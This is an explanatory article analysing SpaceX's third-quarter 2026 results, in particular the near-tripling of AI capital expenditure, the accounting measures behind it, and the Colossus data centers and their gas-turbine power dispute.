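# SpaceX's AI spending in the third quarter of 2026: what tripled, what it bought and how it is paid for

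## SpaceX, xAI and the results of October 2026

Space Exploration Technologies Corp., or SpaceX, is an American company that launches rockets, sells satellite internet access under the name Starlink, and develops artificial intelligence. Elon Musk founded it in 2002 and still runs it. Most of its AI business came with the purchase of xAI, another of Musk's companies, in February 2026. On 20 October 2026 SpaceX reported capital expenditure (money spent on assets meant to last, such as chips and buildings) of $19.6 billion for July to September, nearly three times as much as a year earlier. Of that, $16.4 billion went to AI, according to KSL's *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*.

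### How a rocket company came to own an AI developer

For its first seventeen years, SpaceX mainly launched satellites and cargo into orbit for governments and companies. In 2019 it began launching its own communication satellites, the Starlink network, according to the company profile in Morningstar's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp*.

xAI grew up separately. Musk founded it in 2023, and it built Grok, a large language model (the kind of system behind AI chatbots). On 28 March 2025 xAI acquired X, the social network formerly called Twitter, which Musk had bought in 2022. SpaceX then acquired the combined company. PitchBook's *SpaceX Initiation Report* (2026) dates the announcement to 2 February 2026, and The Primer Desk, a website that explains company filings, gives the same day as the one on which SpaceX absorbed xAI. The deal put a value of $1.25 trillion on the two companies together,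 a figure that appears in Nairametrics' *SpaceX revenue jumps 161% to $14.58 billion* (2026).

Musk controlled all three companies, so accounting rules treat the mergers as a reorganization of his existing businesses. SpaceX therefore restated its past results as if it had owned xAI and X all along. In its October report, revenue for the third quarter of 2025 includes $813 million from AI and social media businesses that SpaceX did not own at the time.

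Four months after the xAI deal, SpaceX sold shares to the public for the first time. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the amended prospectus of June 2026, offered 555,555,555 shares at an expected $135 each, or $75 billion in total. Michigan Public's *SpaceX's revenue rises as its once-soaring stock price drifts back to Earth* (2026) notes that it was the largest initial public offering in history. Trading began on the Nasdaq on 12 June under the symbol SPCX. The first trade was at $150, and Stock Analysis' *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. (SPCX)* gives the first day's close as $160.95, 19% above the offer price.

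The share price peaked at $225.64 later in June and then fell back. It dropped 14% in August, the day after SpaceX's first quarterly report as a public company. Freedom Bunker, a website that reposts market commentary, attributed the drop partly to fear that insiders would sell as soon as the first restrictions on their shares expired. KSAT's *SpaceX turns a profit after a string of losses* (2026) points to another worry, that the company was spending too much on competing with the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic. The shares closed at $147.79 on 20 October, just before the results came out, according to The Business Times' *SpaceX profit beats estimates on 161% revenue jump*. SpaceX had about 13.6 billion shares outstanding that month, according to its quarterly report, *Form 10-Q* (2026). At the closing price, they were worth about $2 trillion.

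The last of the mergers was with Anysphere, a firm founded in 2022 that makes Cursor, a tool that uses AI to write and edit software. In April 2026 the two companies announced a partnership that gave SpaceX an option to buy Anysphere at a valuation of $60 billion. On 16 June, four days after its shares began trading, SpaceX told the US securities regulator that it would buy the firm and pay entirely in its own shares, according to Daily Sabah's *Fresh off IPO, SpaceX to buy AI coding platform Cursor for $60B* (2026). The purchase closed on 14 August. SpaceX owned Cursor for just under seven weeks of the third quarter, and in that time Cursor brought in $608 million of revenue, according to the Mexican business magazine Expansión.

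The $19.6 billion of capital expenditure went on equipment, buildings and similar assets. It excludes the $60 billion for Cursor and the value of the xAI merger, because the purchase price of a company does not count as capital expenditure.

SpaceX says in the same filing that it is also evaluating a merger with Tesla, Musk's electric-car company, though neither company had committed to a deal by late October.

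### Three segments, one of them renamed

SpaceX divides its accounts into three segments, parts of the business with their own published revenue and profit.

The Space segment launches rockets for customers, flies government missions and develops Starship, a very large rocket that the company intends to make fully reusable. Most launches no longer earn money from outside customers. SpaceX completed 35 launches in the third quarter of 2026, and 23 of them were for its own purposes, mainly launching Starlink satellites.

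The Connectivity segment is mostly Starlink, which had 13.6 million consumer subscribers at the end of September, up from 7.2 million a year earlier. They paid an average of $69 a month. The segment has long been the company's main source of profit.

The AI segment includes Grok, the social network X, the Colossus data centers that xAI built and, since August, Cursor. It sells advertising, subscriptions and software, but most of its revenue now comes from renting computing capacity to other companies.

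In 2025 the AI segment had the lowest revenue of SpaceX's three segments and by far the largest loss. According to figures the venture investor Tunguz drew from SpaceX's prospectus, Starlink had revenue of $11.4 billion and an operating margin of 39%, Space had $4.1 billion and a margin of minus 16%, and AI had $3.2 billion and a margin of minus 199%, which means it spent about three dollars for every dollar of revenue. The AI segment's loss of roughly $6.4 billion exceeded Starlink's operating profit and left the whole company with an operating loss of $2.6 billion.

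In the October results, the AI segment has a new name, "Super Intelligence", or SI. Expansión links the change to requests by President Donald Trump to replace the term "artificial intelligence". Only the name changed, as the segment's revenue for the second quarter of 2026 is $2.56 billion in both August's reports and October's.

### What the accounting terms measure

SpaceX's results include several figures that a reader could take for "profit", and they differ by billions of dollars. The example of a single chip shows why.

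Suppose a company buys an AI chip for $40,000, uses it for five years and then throws it away. It rents the chip out for $20,000 a year and pays $4,000 a year for electricity, repairs and staff. (The rent and running costs are invented round numbers.) The $40,000 is capital expenditure, or capex. The company pays all of it in the first year, but when calculating profit it spreads the cost over the five years, subtracting $8,000 a year as depreciation.

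Operating expense, in the broad sense, is everything that the company charges against a year's revenue for running the business. Here it consists of the $4,000 of running costs and the $8,000 of depreciation. What remains of the rent, $8,000, is operating income. EBITDA stands for earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization (amortization is depreciation for things one cannot touch, such as patents). It leaves the $8,000 charge out, and so comes to $16,000. The word "adjusted" means that a company also leaves out other items of its own choosing. Free cash flow is the cash that comes in from operations minus capital expenditure. Leaving interest and tax aside, the chip gives these figures:

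| | Year 1 | Each of years 2 to 5 | All five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure | $40,000 | $0 | $40,000 |
| Rent received | $20,000 | $20,000 | $100,000 |
| Running costs | $4,000 | $4,000 | $20,000 |
| Depreciation | $8,000 | $8,000 | $40,000 |
| Operating income | $8,000 | $8,000 | $40,000 |
| EBITDA | $16,000 | $16,000 | $80,000 |
| Free cash flow | −$24,000 | $16,000 | $40,000 |

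Over the chip's whole life, operating income and free cash flow both total $40,000. They differ only in timing, but that matters for a company that buys more chips every quarter. Most of its equipment is always in its first year, so it can report a healthy operating income while it spends far more cash than it brings in. EBITDA totals $80,000 over the five years, twice as much as either measure, because it leaves out the price of the chip.

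Operating income also depends on the company's guess about how long the chip will last. If the company guesses four years instead of five, depreciation rises to $10,000 a year and operating income falls to $6,000, though the company receives and spends the same amount of cash.

SpaceX defines adjusted EBITDA as operating income plus depreciation and amortization, share-based pay, asset write-downs and reorganization costs. CMC Invest's *SpaceX Information Leaflet* (2026), produced for British investors in the share offering, shows the calculation for each segment. Connectivity had operating income of $4.4 billion in 2025. Adding back $2.4 billion of depreciation and amortization and $0.4 billion of share-based pay gives adjusted EBITDA of $7.2 billion.

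### The third quarter

SpaceX's revenue for July to September 2026 was $14.58 billion, up 161% from $5.58 billion a year earlier and nearly double the previous quarter's $7.81 billion. Analysts had expected $12.72 billion. The segment figures below come mainly from Expansión. Year-earlier revenue comes from Gulf News' *SpaceX revenue soars 161% in Q3*, except for the Space segment, where it is calculated from the segment's 6% growth.

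| Segment | Revenue, Q3 2026 | Revenue, Q3 2025 | Growth | Operating income, Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI ("Super Intelligence") | $7.56 billion | $0.81 billion | 830% | $431 million |
| Connectivity | $5.25 billion | $3.1 billion | 69% | $2,367 million |
| Space | $1.77 billion | $1.7 billion | 6% | −$7 million |
| Whole company | $14.58 billion | $5.58 billion | 161% | $2,791 million |

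Three-quarters of the growth came from the AI segment, which overtook Starlink to become the largest by revenue. Press accounts give different figures for the segment's growth because they measure from different quarters. Gerut (2026) writes in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* that AI revenue nearly tripled, which is the change since the second quarter. Most other reports give the increase since the third quarter of 2025, which was more than ninefold.

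Connectivity, however, earned about 85% of the company's operating income. Its operating margin was 45%, compared with just under 6% for the AI segment. That was still a large improvement for the AI segment, which lost $1.7 billion in the same quarter of 2025, because its revenue rose by $6.7 billion over the year while its costs rose by $4.6 billion. This is only one quarter, though, and SpaceX has cautioned that the AI business will need sustained investment before it is consistently profitable.

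For the company as a whole, operating income was $2.79 billion, against a loss of $143 million in the second quarter. Net income, what is left after interest, tax and everything else, was $4.4 billion, or 35 cents a share. A year earlier SpaceX had made a net loss of $1.1 billion, or $1.05 billion in the more exact figure of Dünya's *SpaceX'in geliri üçüncü çeyrekte yüzde 161 arttı*. (Gerut gives that loss as $5.5 billion, which is in fact about the size of the improvement from one year to the next.)

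Net income is rarely so much larger than operating income, since interest and tax normally reduce it. Freedom Bunker attributes the difference to $1 billion of "other income", or gains from outside the company's regular business, and a tax benefit of $390 million. Together with operating income these make about $4.2 billion. The remaining $0.2 billion may be rounding or some smaller item. A little over a third of the quarter's net income did not come from launching rockets, connecting subscribers or renting out computers, and nothing in the reported figures suggests that it will recur. Operating income is a better guide to how the businesses are doing, and it also beat analysts' forecasts.

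Adjusted EBITDA was $8.8 billion, about four times the $2.2 billion of a year earlier. The AI segment supplied about $5 billion of this, more than any other segment, according to Teslarati's *SpaceX delivers blockbuster Q3 results as Super Intelligence segment booms* (2026). The segment's operating income was about $4.5 billion lower than its adjusted EBITDA, which put it a distant second by that measure. Most of the difference is presumably depreciation on chips and data centers, with share-based pay making up much of the rest. SpaceX's capital expenditure in the quarter was more than twice its adjusted EBITDA, and depreciation will grow as the equipment it bought enters service.

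## What tripled, and compared with what

SpaceX's capital expenditure across the whole company, including rockets and satellites, nearly tripled in the third quarter of 2026. It rose from $6.880 billion in the same quarter of 2025 to $19.593 billion, or 2.8 times as much, according to *SpaceX发布2026年第三季度财报* (2026), a summary of the results on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Reuters correctly reported in English that capital spending had "nearly tripled", in a story carried by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA.

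In its German coverage, Reuters wrote in the headline that AI spending had tripled, and in the article that spending on new data centers had nearly tripled "in the past months". The near-tripling was in the whole company's capex, compared with a year earlier. AI capex grew faster over that year, to roughly three and a half times its earlier level, but it grew by only 4% over the most recent quarter.

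### Company capex, AI capex and AI operating costs

The AI segment's capex was $16.444 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *SpaceX“卖算力”见效*, a report by a Chinese business journalist (胡, 2026). SpaceX's annual and half-year figures allow a fairly close estimate for the same quarter of 2025.

SpaceX's capex in 2025 was $20.737 billion, including $12.727 billion for AI, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *The Eye-Watering Sum SpaceX Spent Last Year Reveals What’s Really Coming Next* (2026). SpaceX (2026) reported $6.965 billion for the first half of the year, including $3.316 billion for AI. That leaves $9.4 billion of AI capex in the second half, and $4.4 billion for the Space and Connectivity segments together. The company's total capex was almost the same in the third quarter ($6.88 billion) as in the fourth ($6.89 billion). If Space and Connectivity also spread their spending evenly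 across the two quarters, they spent about $2.2 billion in the third quarter, and the remaining $4.7 billion went to AI.

That last assumption could be off. Space and Connectivity together spent $1.6 billion in the first quarter of 2025 and $2.1 billion in the second, so anything from $1.8 billion to $2.6 billion is plausible for the third. AI capex would then have been between $4.3 billion and $5.1 billion, and the 2026 figure would be 3.2 to 3.8 times as large. Even the low end is above the 2.8 times for the company as a whole, because the combined capex of Space and Connectivity grew only from about $2.2 billion to $3.1 billion. AI accounted for roughly $11.7 billion of the $12.7 billion increase in total capex.

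"AI spending" can also mean the cost of running the AI business. The segment's costs and expenses rose by $4.6 billion over the year, mainly because SpaceX kept building computing infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). In the third quarter of 2025, revenue of $813 million and an operating loss of $1,722 million imply costs of $2.5 billion. A year later, revenue of $7,560 million and operating income of $431 million imply costs of $7.1 billion. By coincidence, this measure also rose to 2.8 times its year-earlier level.

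| Measure | Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capex, whole company | $6.88 billion | $19.59 billion | 2.8 |
| Capex, AI segment | about $4.7 billion (estimate) | $16.44 billion | about 3.5 |
| Costs and expenses, AI segment | $2.54 billion | $7.13 billion | 2.8 |

The 2026 figure includes $1.2 billion of share-based pay from the Cursor purchase, as 胡 notes, so not all of the rise in costs came from data centers. Without that pay, costs would have been $5.9 billion, or 2.3 times the earlier level.

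The AI segment spent an estimated $19 billion in the third quarter, more than five-sixths of it on capex. This estimate adds capex to the segment's costs, excluding depreciation and share-based pay. Depreciation is left out because SpaceX has already counted the equipment as capex. In the second quarter of 2026, depreciation and amortization came to $1.9 billion, about half of the segment's $3.8 billion of costs. The remaining costs equal revenue minus adjusted EBITDA (apart from reorganization costs and write-downs, which are usually small), and were about $2.6 billion in the third quarter.

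Capex and costs also move at different times, because equipment adds to costs only once it is in use. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, the segment's costs nearly doubled, from $3.8 billion to $7.1 billion, while its capex hardly changed. Cursor accounts for some of the increase. Much of the rest is to be expected after very large equipment purchases in the spring.

### Why buying xAI did not produce the rise

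SpaceX owned xAI in the third quarter of 2026 but not in the third quarter of 2025, so the merger itself might have inflated the comparison by adding an expensive business to only one side.

SpaceX has recast its past results as if it had always owned xAI and X, so adding those companies to its accounts does not explain the increase. The amended prospectus, SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), applies this to every period in the accounts. Capex for 2025 therefore includes the chips and buildings that xAI bought while it was still a separate company.

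The near-tripling compares $19.6 billion with a 2025 figure recast to include xAI and X. Without them, SpaceX's capex in the third quarter of 2025 would have been about $2.2 billion, for rockets and satellites, and $19.6 billion would have been about nine times as much.

Cursor is treated differently because Musk did not control Anysphere before the purchase. SpaceX's accounts include Anysphere's results only from 14 August 2026, and the 2025 figures include none. This affects revenue and operating costs much more than capex. Cursor is a software business and presumably added little to the $16.4 billion of capex in its first seven weeks.

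### AI capex by year

AI capex was already rising before the third quarter. In 2023, the year Musk founded xAI, it was $463 million, about a tenth of the company's total capex on the recast basis. It passed half of the total in 2024.

| Period | AI capex | Whole-company capex | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.46 billion | $4.42 billion | 10% |
| 2024 | $5.63 billion | $11.16 billion | 50% |
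| 2025 | $12.73 billion | $20.74 billion | 61% |
| January to September 2026 | $40.00 billion | $48.07 billion | 83% |

AI capex in the first nine months of 2026 was more than three times that of all of 2025, and about twice that of 2023, 2024 and 2025 combined. Capex in the third quarter alone exceeded that of any previous full year.

Capex on rockets and satellites also grew, though far more slowly. It rose from $4.0 billion in 2023 to $8.0 billion in 2025, and was $8.1 billion in the first nine months of 2026. By this measure, SpaceX has not cut back on its older businesses to pay for its data centers.

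The journalist 黄 (2026) points out in *SpaceX越来越像一家AI算力公司* that the total for the nine months was about 3.5 times that of a year earlier. That is higher than the third quarter's multiple of 2.8, and the gap is wider for AI alone.

### Why the growth rate went from 3 to 21 and back

The quarterly figures show where the gap comes from. SpaceX published AI capex for the first two quarters of 2026, the second quarter of 2025 and the first half of 2025. Subtracting the second quarter of 2025 from the first half gives the first quarter. The figure for the third quarter of 2025 is the estimate worked out above.

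| Quarter | AI capex, 2025 | AI capex, 2026 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $2.57 billion | $7.72 billion | 3.0 |
| April to June | $0.75 billion | $15.83 billion | 21.1 |
| July to September | about $4.7 billion | $16.44 billion | about 3.5 |
| Nine months together | about $8.0 billion | $40.00 billion | about 5.0 |

SpaceX's AI capex was 21 times its year-earlier level in the second quarter of 2026 and about three and a half times in the third. SpaceX still spent $0.6 billion more on AI in the third quarter than in the second. The ratio fell because AI capex in the third quarter of 2025 was about six times as large as in the second quarter of that year.

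Data center spending is uneven because developers put up a building, bring in power and cooling, and then fill it with chips in very large batches. A single batch can cost billions of dollars, so a quarter's capex depends heavily on which batches fall within it. The $749 million of capex in the second quarter of 2025 would have bought fewer than 19,000 chips at $40,000 each, even if none of it had gone to buildings or power. By comparison, 胡 reports that Musk now expects SpaceX to put about 220,000 Nvidia chips into service every month.

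The growth ratios are sensitive to delivery dates. In an invented example, a batch of 50,000 chips costing $2 billion enters the accounts in late June 2025 instead of early July. The second-quarter base would then have been $2.75 billion instead of $0.75 billion, and the growth to 2026 would have been 5.8 times instead of 21. The third-quarter base would have fallen to about $2.7 billion, and its growth would have been about 6 times instead of 3.5. Moving the delivery by a week or two would have changed "nearly tripled" to "more than quadrupled" for the whole company, without changing how much SpaceX spent in either year.

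Comparisons over longer periods are less sensitive to this. AI capex in the first nine months of 2026 was about five times that of the same period of 2025, with a range of 4.8 to 5.3 given the uncertainty in the estimate for the third quarter of 2025. About five is therefore a better estimate than 3.5 or 21 of how much faster SpaceX is building AI infrastructure than it was a year ago.

Although AI capex tripled, it rose by only 4% between the second quarter of 2026 and the third, from $15.83 billion to $16.44 billion. Nearly all of its growth within the year came between the first quarter and the second, when it doubled. Whole-company capex rose by 7% in the third quarter, and Space and Connectivity contributed about half of that increase despite being much smaller than AI. SpaceX expects another steep rise in the fourth quarter, so the slowdown may be as much a matter of timing as the 21-fold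 jump was.

Investors seem to have paid more attention to the amounts than to the ratios. Total capex in the second quarter was $18.37 billion, while analysts had expected roughly $13 billion. SiliconANGLE (2026) called this the figure that moved the stock, which dropped the next day. Third-quarter capex was higher, at $19.6 billion, but in line with expectations, according to onvista's *SpaceX schlägt Erwartungen und weist Milliarden-Gewinn aus* (2026), and the shares rose after the results.

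### What capex leaves out

Capex is the best single measure of how fast SpaceX is adding computers, but it covers only part of the company's AI commitments. The largest commitment it leaves out is the $60 billion purchase of Cursor, which exceeded all of SpaceX's capex in the first nine months of 2026. SpaceX paid in shares, so the cost fell on existing shareholders, who now own a smaller part of the company.

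Some leased equipment is also missing. A machine on a long lease can appear on a company's balance sheet even though the company never bought it. SpaceX lists such assets separately from its property, plant and equipment, as "finance lease right-of-use assets". They came to $1.1 billion at the end of June 2026, compared with $65.7 billion of property, and had fallen slightly since December, so leaving them out hides little of the recent growth. Shorter rentals go into operating costs.

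So do salaries, electricity and most research. The AI segment spent $2.2 billion on research and development alone in the second quarter of 2026, nearly twice as much as a year earlier. The company attributed the increase in the segment's costs mainly to research infrastructure, so part of the $2.2 billion is again the cost of computers rather than researchers.

The quarter's figure also omits orders for future delivery, but unlike the other omissions, these will become capex later. A company may sign a contract for chips many months before it receives and pays for them, so it can be committed to spending billions of dollars that the figure doesn't yet include. Fakti.bg's *SpaceX beats expectations with $14.6 billion in revenue* (2026) reports that the finance chief forecast capex of $35 billion to $40 billion for the fourth quarter, which gives some idea of how much was still to come when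 the third quarter ended.

Capex can also differ from the cash a company pays out in a quarter, because the company may receive equipment in one quarter and pay for it in another. The gap should be small over longer periods, and SpaceX's balance sheet shows no sign of a large one. Property, plant and equipment, net of depreciation, grew by $23.1 billion in the first half of 2026. Adding back $5.3 billion of depreciation and amortization gives $28.4 billion, close to the $28.5 billion of capex that SpaceX reported for those six months. This check is rough because some of the amortization belongs to other assets.

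The AI segment's capex also depends on what SpaceX counts in that segment. Spending on Starship falls under the Space segment, even though SpaceX eventually wants to use the rocket to put AI computers into orbit. The AI segment includes the social network X, so part of its capex, probably a small part, may have nothing to do with AI models.

### Other figures that nearly tripled

Several other numbers in the October coverage grew by about the same factor as capex and are easy to confuse with it. AI revenue also nearly tripled, but in a single quarter rather than over a year. Computing capacity rose 2.8 times over the year. Gerut reports that analysts expect SpaceX's annual capex to nearly triple between 2026 and 2028.

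AI revenue grew much faster than AI capex over both the quarter and the year, though from a far lower level. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, revenue nearly tripled while capex rose by 4%. Over the full year, revenue rose more than ninefold and capex about three and a half times. For each dollar of AI revenue, SpaceX had about $5.80 of AI capex in the third quarter of 2025, $6.20 in the second quarter of 2026 and $2.20 in the third. Someone who confuses the two periods and reads that AI revenue and AI spending both "nearly tripled" might wrongly conclude that they are growing at the same rate.

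## What the money bought

SpaceX's AI capex goes almost entirely into data centers. On its August earnings call, SpaceX (2026) said it spent $15.8 billion on AI computing infrastructure in the second quarter, which was the AI segment's entire capex for that period. The data centers it has described so far are in Memphis, Tennessee, and nearby Southaven, Mississippi. SpaceX had 1.7 gigawatts (GW) of computing capacity at the end of September 2026, up from 0.6 GW a year earlier, according to Gulf News' *SpaceX revenue surges 161% to $14.6 billion in Q3*. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

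### What an AI data center contains

The most expensive parts are the GPUs, the chips that do the calculations for AI models. Each is packaged with its own very fast memory, because a GPU can calculate faster than ordinary memory can supply data. Servers hold several GPUs along with ordinary processors, and high-speed networking links the servers. Training a large model means dividing one calculation among tens of thousands of GPUs. They have to exchange results constantly, so a slow network would leave them waiting.

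Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. SpaceX removes the heat by running liquid coolant directly to the chips, which lets it fit more of them into each rack. A site also needs substations and transformers to bring in electricity at the right voltage, and generators or batteries for when the supply falls short.

*SpaceX (Q3 Results)*, an analysis by the British investment platform Hargreaves Lansdown, puts the cost of 1 GW of capacity at about $30 billion to $50 billion. In a draft prospectus of March 2026, SpaceX cited an industry benchmark of $12.3 million per megawatt, or $12.3 billion per gigawatt, for constructing a data center. If both figures are right, construction makes up 25% to 40% of the total, and the equipment inside, mainly GPUs with their memory, servers and networking, makes up the rest. This split is rough because the two sources may define construction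 and equipment differently.

SpaceX says it builds for far less than the benchmark. The same draft gives construction costs of $2.7 million per megawatt for the first two clusters of chips at the site now called Colossus II. The figure can hardly include the chips. The two clusters have a combined power of 430 megawatts, so they would have cost about $1.2 billion to build. That is about $5,300 for each of their 220,000 GPUs, and a GPU of this kind costs tens of thousands of dollars.

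SpaceX removed the figure of $2.7 million per megawatt before it published the prospectus. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says only that construction costs were "considerably lower than industry benchmarks". PitchBook noticed the deletion, but its analysis, in Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*, treats the figure as the full cost of the infrastructure. Hargreaves Lansdown's range for the full cost is 11 to 19 times as high.

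Part of the saving probably comes from reusing old buildings. SpaceX put all its existing data centers on former industrial sites, and the first one went into the shell of a factory. It can keep saving money this way only as long as suitable sites are available.

SpaceX has published little else about how its AI capex divides among chips, buildings and power. On the August call, its finance chief, Bret Johnsen, gave a single total for the quarter. The quarterly report gives one component. SpaceX bought $295 million of Megapacks, Tesla's container-sized batteries, according to Space Daily's *SpaceX spent $15.8 billion building AI compute infrastructure in just three months* (2026). That was just under 2% of the quarter's AI capex.

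The high price of chips also affects the order in which SpaceX builds. Musk said on the August call that the company aims to have far more power, cooling and electrical equipment than GPUs, because the GPUs cost so much more. Construction of a 220-megawatt cluster costs about $0.6 billion at SpaceX's stated rate. The whole cluster, including chips, costs $8.8 billion at $40 billion per gigawatt, the middle of Hargreaves Lansdown's range. A delay in construction would therefore leave more than $8 billion of chips idle, compared with $0.6 billion of buildings and equipment if the chips were late.

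### Colossus and Colossus II

The older data center, Colossus, is on Paul R. Lowry Road in Memphis. xAI opened it with about 100,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs, and it has since grown to more than 220,000, according to Bavto (2026), who writes for the data center directory Baxtel. Colossus II is at two addresses, on Tulane Road in Memphis and Stateline Road in Southaven. It uses the GB200 and GB300, newer Nvidia products that combine GPUs with an ordinary processor.

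The June prospectus gives the size of each cluster and how long it took to bring into operation. The last column is power divided by the number of chips.

| Cluster | Chips | Power | Time to bring online | Power per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus, first | about 100,000 H100 | 130 MW | 122 days | 1.3 kW |
| Colossus II, first | about 110,000 GB200 | 210 MW | 91 days | 1.9 kW |
| Colossus II, second | 110,000 GB300 | 220 MW | 64 days | 2.0 kW |
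| Colossus II, next phase (planned in June) | at least 220,000 GB300 | over 400 MW | not given | about 1.8 kW |

SpaceX compares the first two of these times with an industry benchmark of about two years for a 100-megawatt data center. That benchmark is for building on an empty site, while SpaceX started with existing industrial buildings. The 64 days for the second cluster at Colossus II were for extending a data center that was already running. SpaceX still built unusually fast, but the comparison exaggerates its speed.

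SpaceX also says it is the first company to deploy a "coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster". "Coherent" means the chips can work together on one calculation. But Colossus and Colossus II reach about 1.0 GW only when added together, according to the prospectus, and the largest single cluster in operation has 0.22 GW. The March draft made the same claim when the combined total was 0.7 GW.

Based on SpaceX's figures, it now has an estimated 900,000 chips. The 220,000 or so GPUs at Colossus account for 0.3 to 0.4 GW, at between 1.3 and 2 kilowatts each, which leaves 1.3 to 1.4 GW of the September total. At 2 kilowatts per chip, that is another 650,000 to 700,000 chips. The Colossus II clusters in the table account for only about 0.8 GW of that, so SpaceX has probably installed around half a gigawatt beyond what it described in June.

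By the same method, the 0.3 GW that SpaceX added in the third quarter works out to about 150,000 chips, or 50,000 a month. SpaceX installed the second cluster at Colossus II at almost the same pace (110,000 chips in 64 days). Because the capacity figures are rounded to a tenth of a gigawatt, the actual rate could be anywhere from 33,000 to 67,000 chips a month. Even the top of that range is less than a third of the 220,000 a month that Musk now expects.

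Musk said on a call in August that SpaceX would build exclusively on Nvidia hardware from then on, starting with Vera Rubin, the generation after the GB300. Standard equipment makes halls quicker to design and fill, but as Bavto points out, a delay at Nvidia or one of its suppliers would hold up the whole program. On the same call, Musk named memory as the industry's current bottleneck. He estimated that memory output was growing about 20% a year and demand 200% or more. If he is even roughly right, memory will push up the price of each new gigawatt.

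### Gas turbines and the dispute in Southaven

Connecting a large data center to the electricity grid can take years. SpaceX shortened the wait by generating much of its own power next to the data centers, known as "behind the meter" generation because the electricity never passes through the utility's meter. According to the prospectus, Colossus buys grid power when it is available and switches to its own generators and Megapacks when the utility cuts the supply. Colossus II can run entirely on SpaceX's own gas power.

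At Southaven, SpaceX began with temporary gas turbines, some mounted on trailers. These are quick to install, but they have brought the company into conflict with regulators and local campaigners. On 31 July 2026, Mississippi's environmental regulator announced an agreed order under which SpaceX will phase out all 69 temporary turbines, Bavto reports. The phaseout could begin in August 2026 and will run until July 2027. A permanent gas plant of about 1.2 GW, which received its permit in March, will replace the turbines.

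The order gives SpaceX up to a year to remove the turbines, but a separate lawsuit could force it to act sooner. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, and the Southern Environmental Law Center are suing over 27 of the turbines under the Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution. The law requires a permit to build certain stationary sources of pollution, so the case depends largely on whether a turbine on a trailer counts as stationary. The groups argue that it does if it runs continuously at a fixed site, and that SpaceX therefore should have obtained permits before installing the turbines. They asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies during a case, and expected a hearing in late August.

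The US Justice Department has asked to join the case and have it dismissed, citing national security and energy security. Both reasons concern the data center's importance and would apply whether or not the turbines needed permits.

In the prospectus, SpaceX pledges to pay for all new power lines and grid upgrades its data centers need, so that the cost does not reach household electricity bills. It also says it cleans and recycles water for cooling. The company has told local officials that it will resume work on a wastewater facility in Memphis by the first quarter of 2027, according to Bavto. None of these commitments addresses air pollution, the subject of the lawsuit.

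The permanent plant may be too small to replace the turbines at the site's current size. A data center needs more electricity than its computers use, mainly for cooling. SpaceX assumes a ratio of 1.2 in its estimate of the world market for AI computing. At that ratio, the Colossus II clusters in the table would need about 1.0 GW at full load, which the plant could supply. If all of SpaceX's other new capacity is also at Colossus II, the site would need about 1.6 GW. Whatever the plant couldn't supply would have to come from the grid or more generators, and SpaceX says it plans to expand both.

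### Installed capacity and capacity in use

SpaceX calls its gigawatt figures "nameplate" compute. The word normally refers to the maximum power printed on a piece of equipment, but Bavto notes that the company did not define it on the August call. It seems to mean the number of installed chips times the rated power of each, without the electricity for cooling. In its market estimate, SpaceX gives the power use of an H100 as 1.3 kilowatts, including the chip's share of the surrounding equipment. For 100,000 chips, that comes to 130 megawatts, exactly the figure SpaceX reports for the first cluster.

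The nameplate figure does not show how many of the chips are doing useful work. SpaceX has to test new clusters before it or its customers can use them, and chips also stand idle because of faults, maintenance or a lack of demand. Chips in use often draw less than their rated power. The prospectus mentions "excess capacity" that SpaceX intended to sell to other companies, so part of the nameplate capacity was evidently unused at the time.

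The market estimate also assumes that the world's AI chips are in use 80% of the time. At that rate, 1.36 GW of SpaceX's 1.7 GW would have been in use at the end of September, though SpaceX's actual rate may differ. The 1.7 GW figure also overstates the capacity available during the quarter. Capacity was 1.4 GW at the start of July, so if SpaceX added the rest at a steady rate, the average was about 1.55 GW.

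Newer chips do more calculations with the same electricity, so 1 GW of GB300s can do considerably more work than 1 GW of H100s. SpaceX's computing power has probably grown faster than its gigawatt total, because nearly all its recent additions are newer chips.

These figures are also not comparable with the power plant capacity that Musk sometimes quotes, which is much larger because SpaceX deliberately builds power and cooling before it installs the chips.

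### The cost of a gigawatt

SpaceX spent $32.3 billion on AI capex in the second and third quarters of 2026 and added 0.7 GW of capacity, which gives a simple estimate of $46 billion per gigawatt. The estimate for the third quarter alone is $55 billion. The table starts in June 2025, when capacity was 0.4 GW. Its 2025 figures depend on the estimate that AI capex was $4.7 billion in the third quarter of that year.

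| Period | AI capex | Capacity at end | Capacity added | Capex per GW added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | about $4.7 billion | 0.6 GW | 0.2 GW | about $24 billion |
| October 2025 to March 2026 | about $12.4 billion | 1.0 GW | 0.4 GW | about $31 billion |
| April to June 2026 | $15.8 billion | 1.4 GW | 0.4 GW | $40 billion |
| July to September 2026 | $16.4 billion | 1.7 GW | 0.3 GW | $55 billion |
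| All 15 months | $49.4 billion | 1.7 GW | 1.3 GW | $38 billion |

The ratio more than doubled in a year, but the cost of building a gigawatt probably rose much less. Rounding alone could account for a good part of the change. If capacity rose from 1.449 GW to 1.651 GW in the third quarter, SpaceX added 0.2 GW at $81 billion per gigawatt. If it rose from 1.351 GW to 1.749 GW, SpaceX added 0.4 GW at $41 billion per gigawatt. Rounding matters far less over the full 15 months, when the range is $35 billion to $41 billion per gigawatt, within Hargreaves Lansdown's range of $30 billion to $50 billion.

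Timing also distorts the ratio, because buildings and power plants come months before the chips, and SpaceX may have to pay suppliers in advance to secure chips or turbines. Any of this spending that enters capex early raises the ratio without adding capacity that quarter. The effect is largest when spending is growing, because the company is paying for more capacity than it is finishing.

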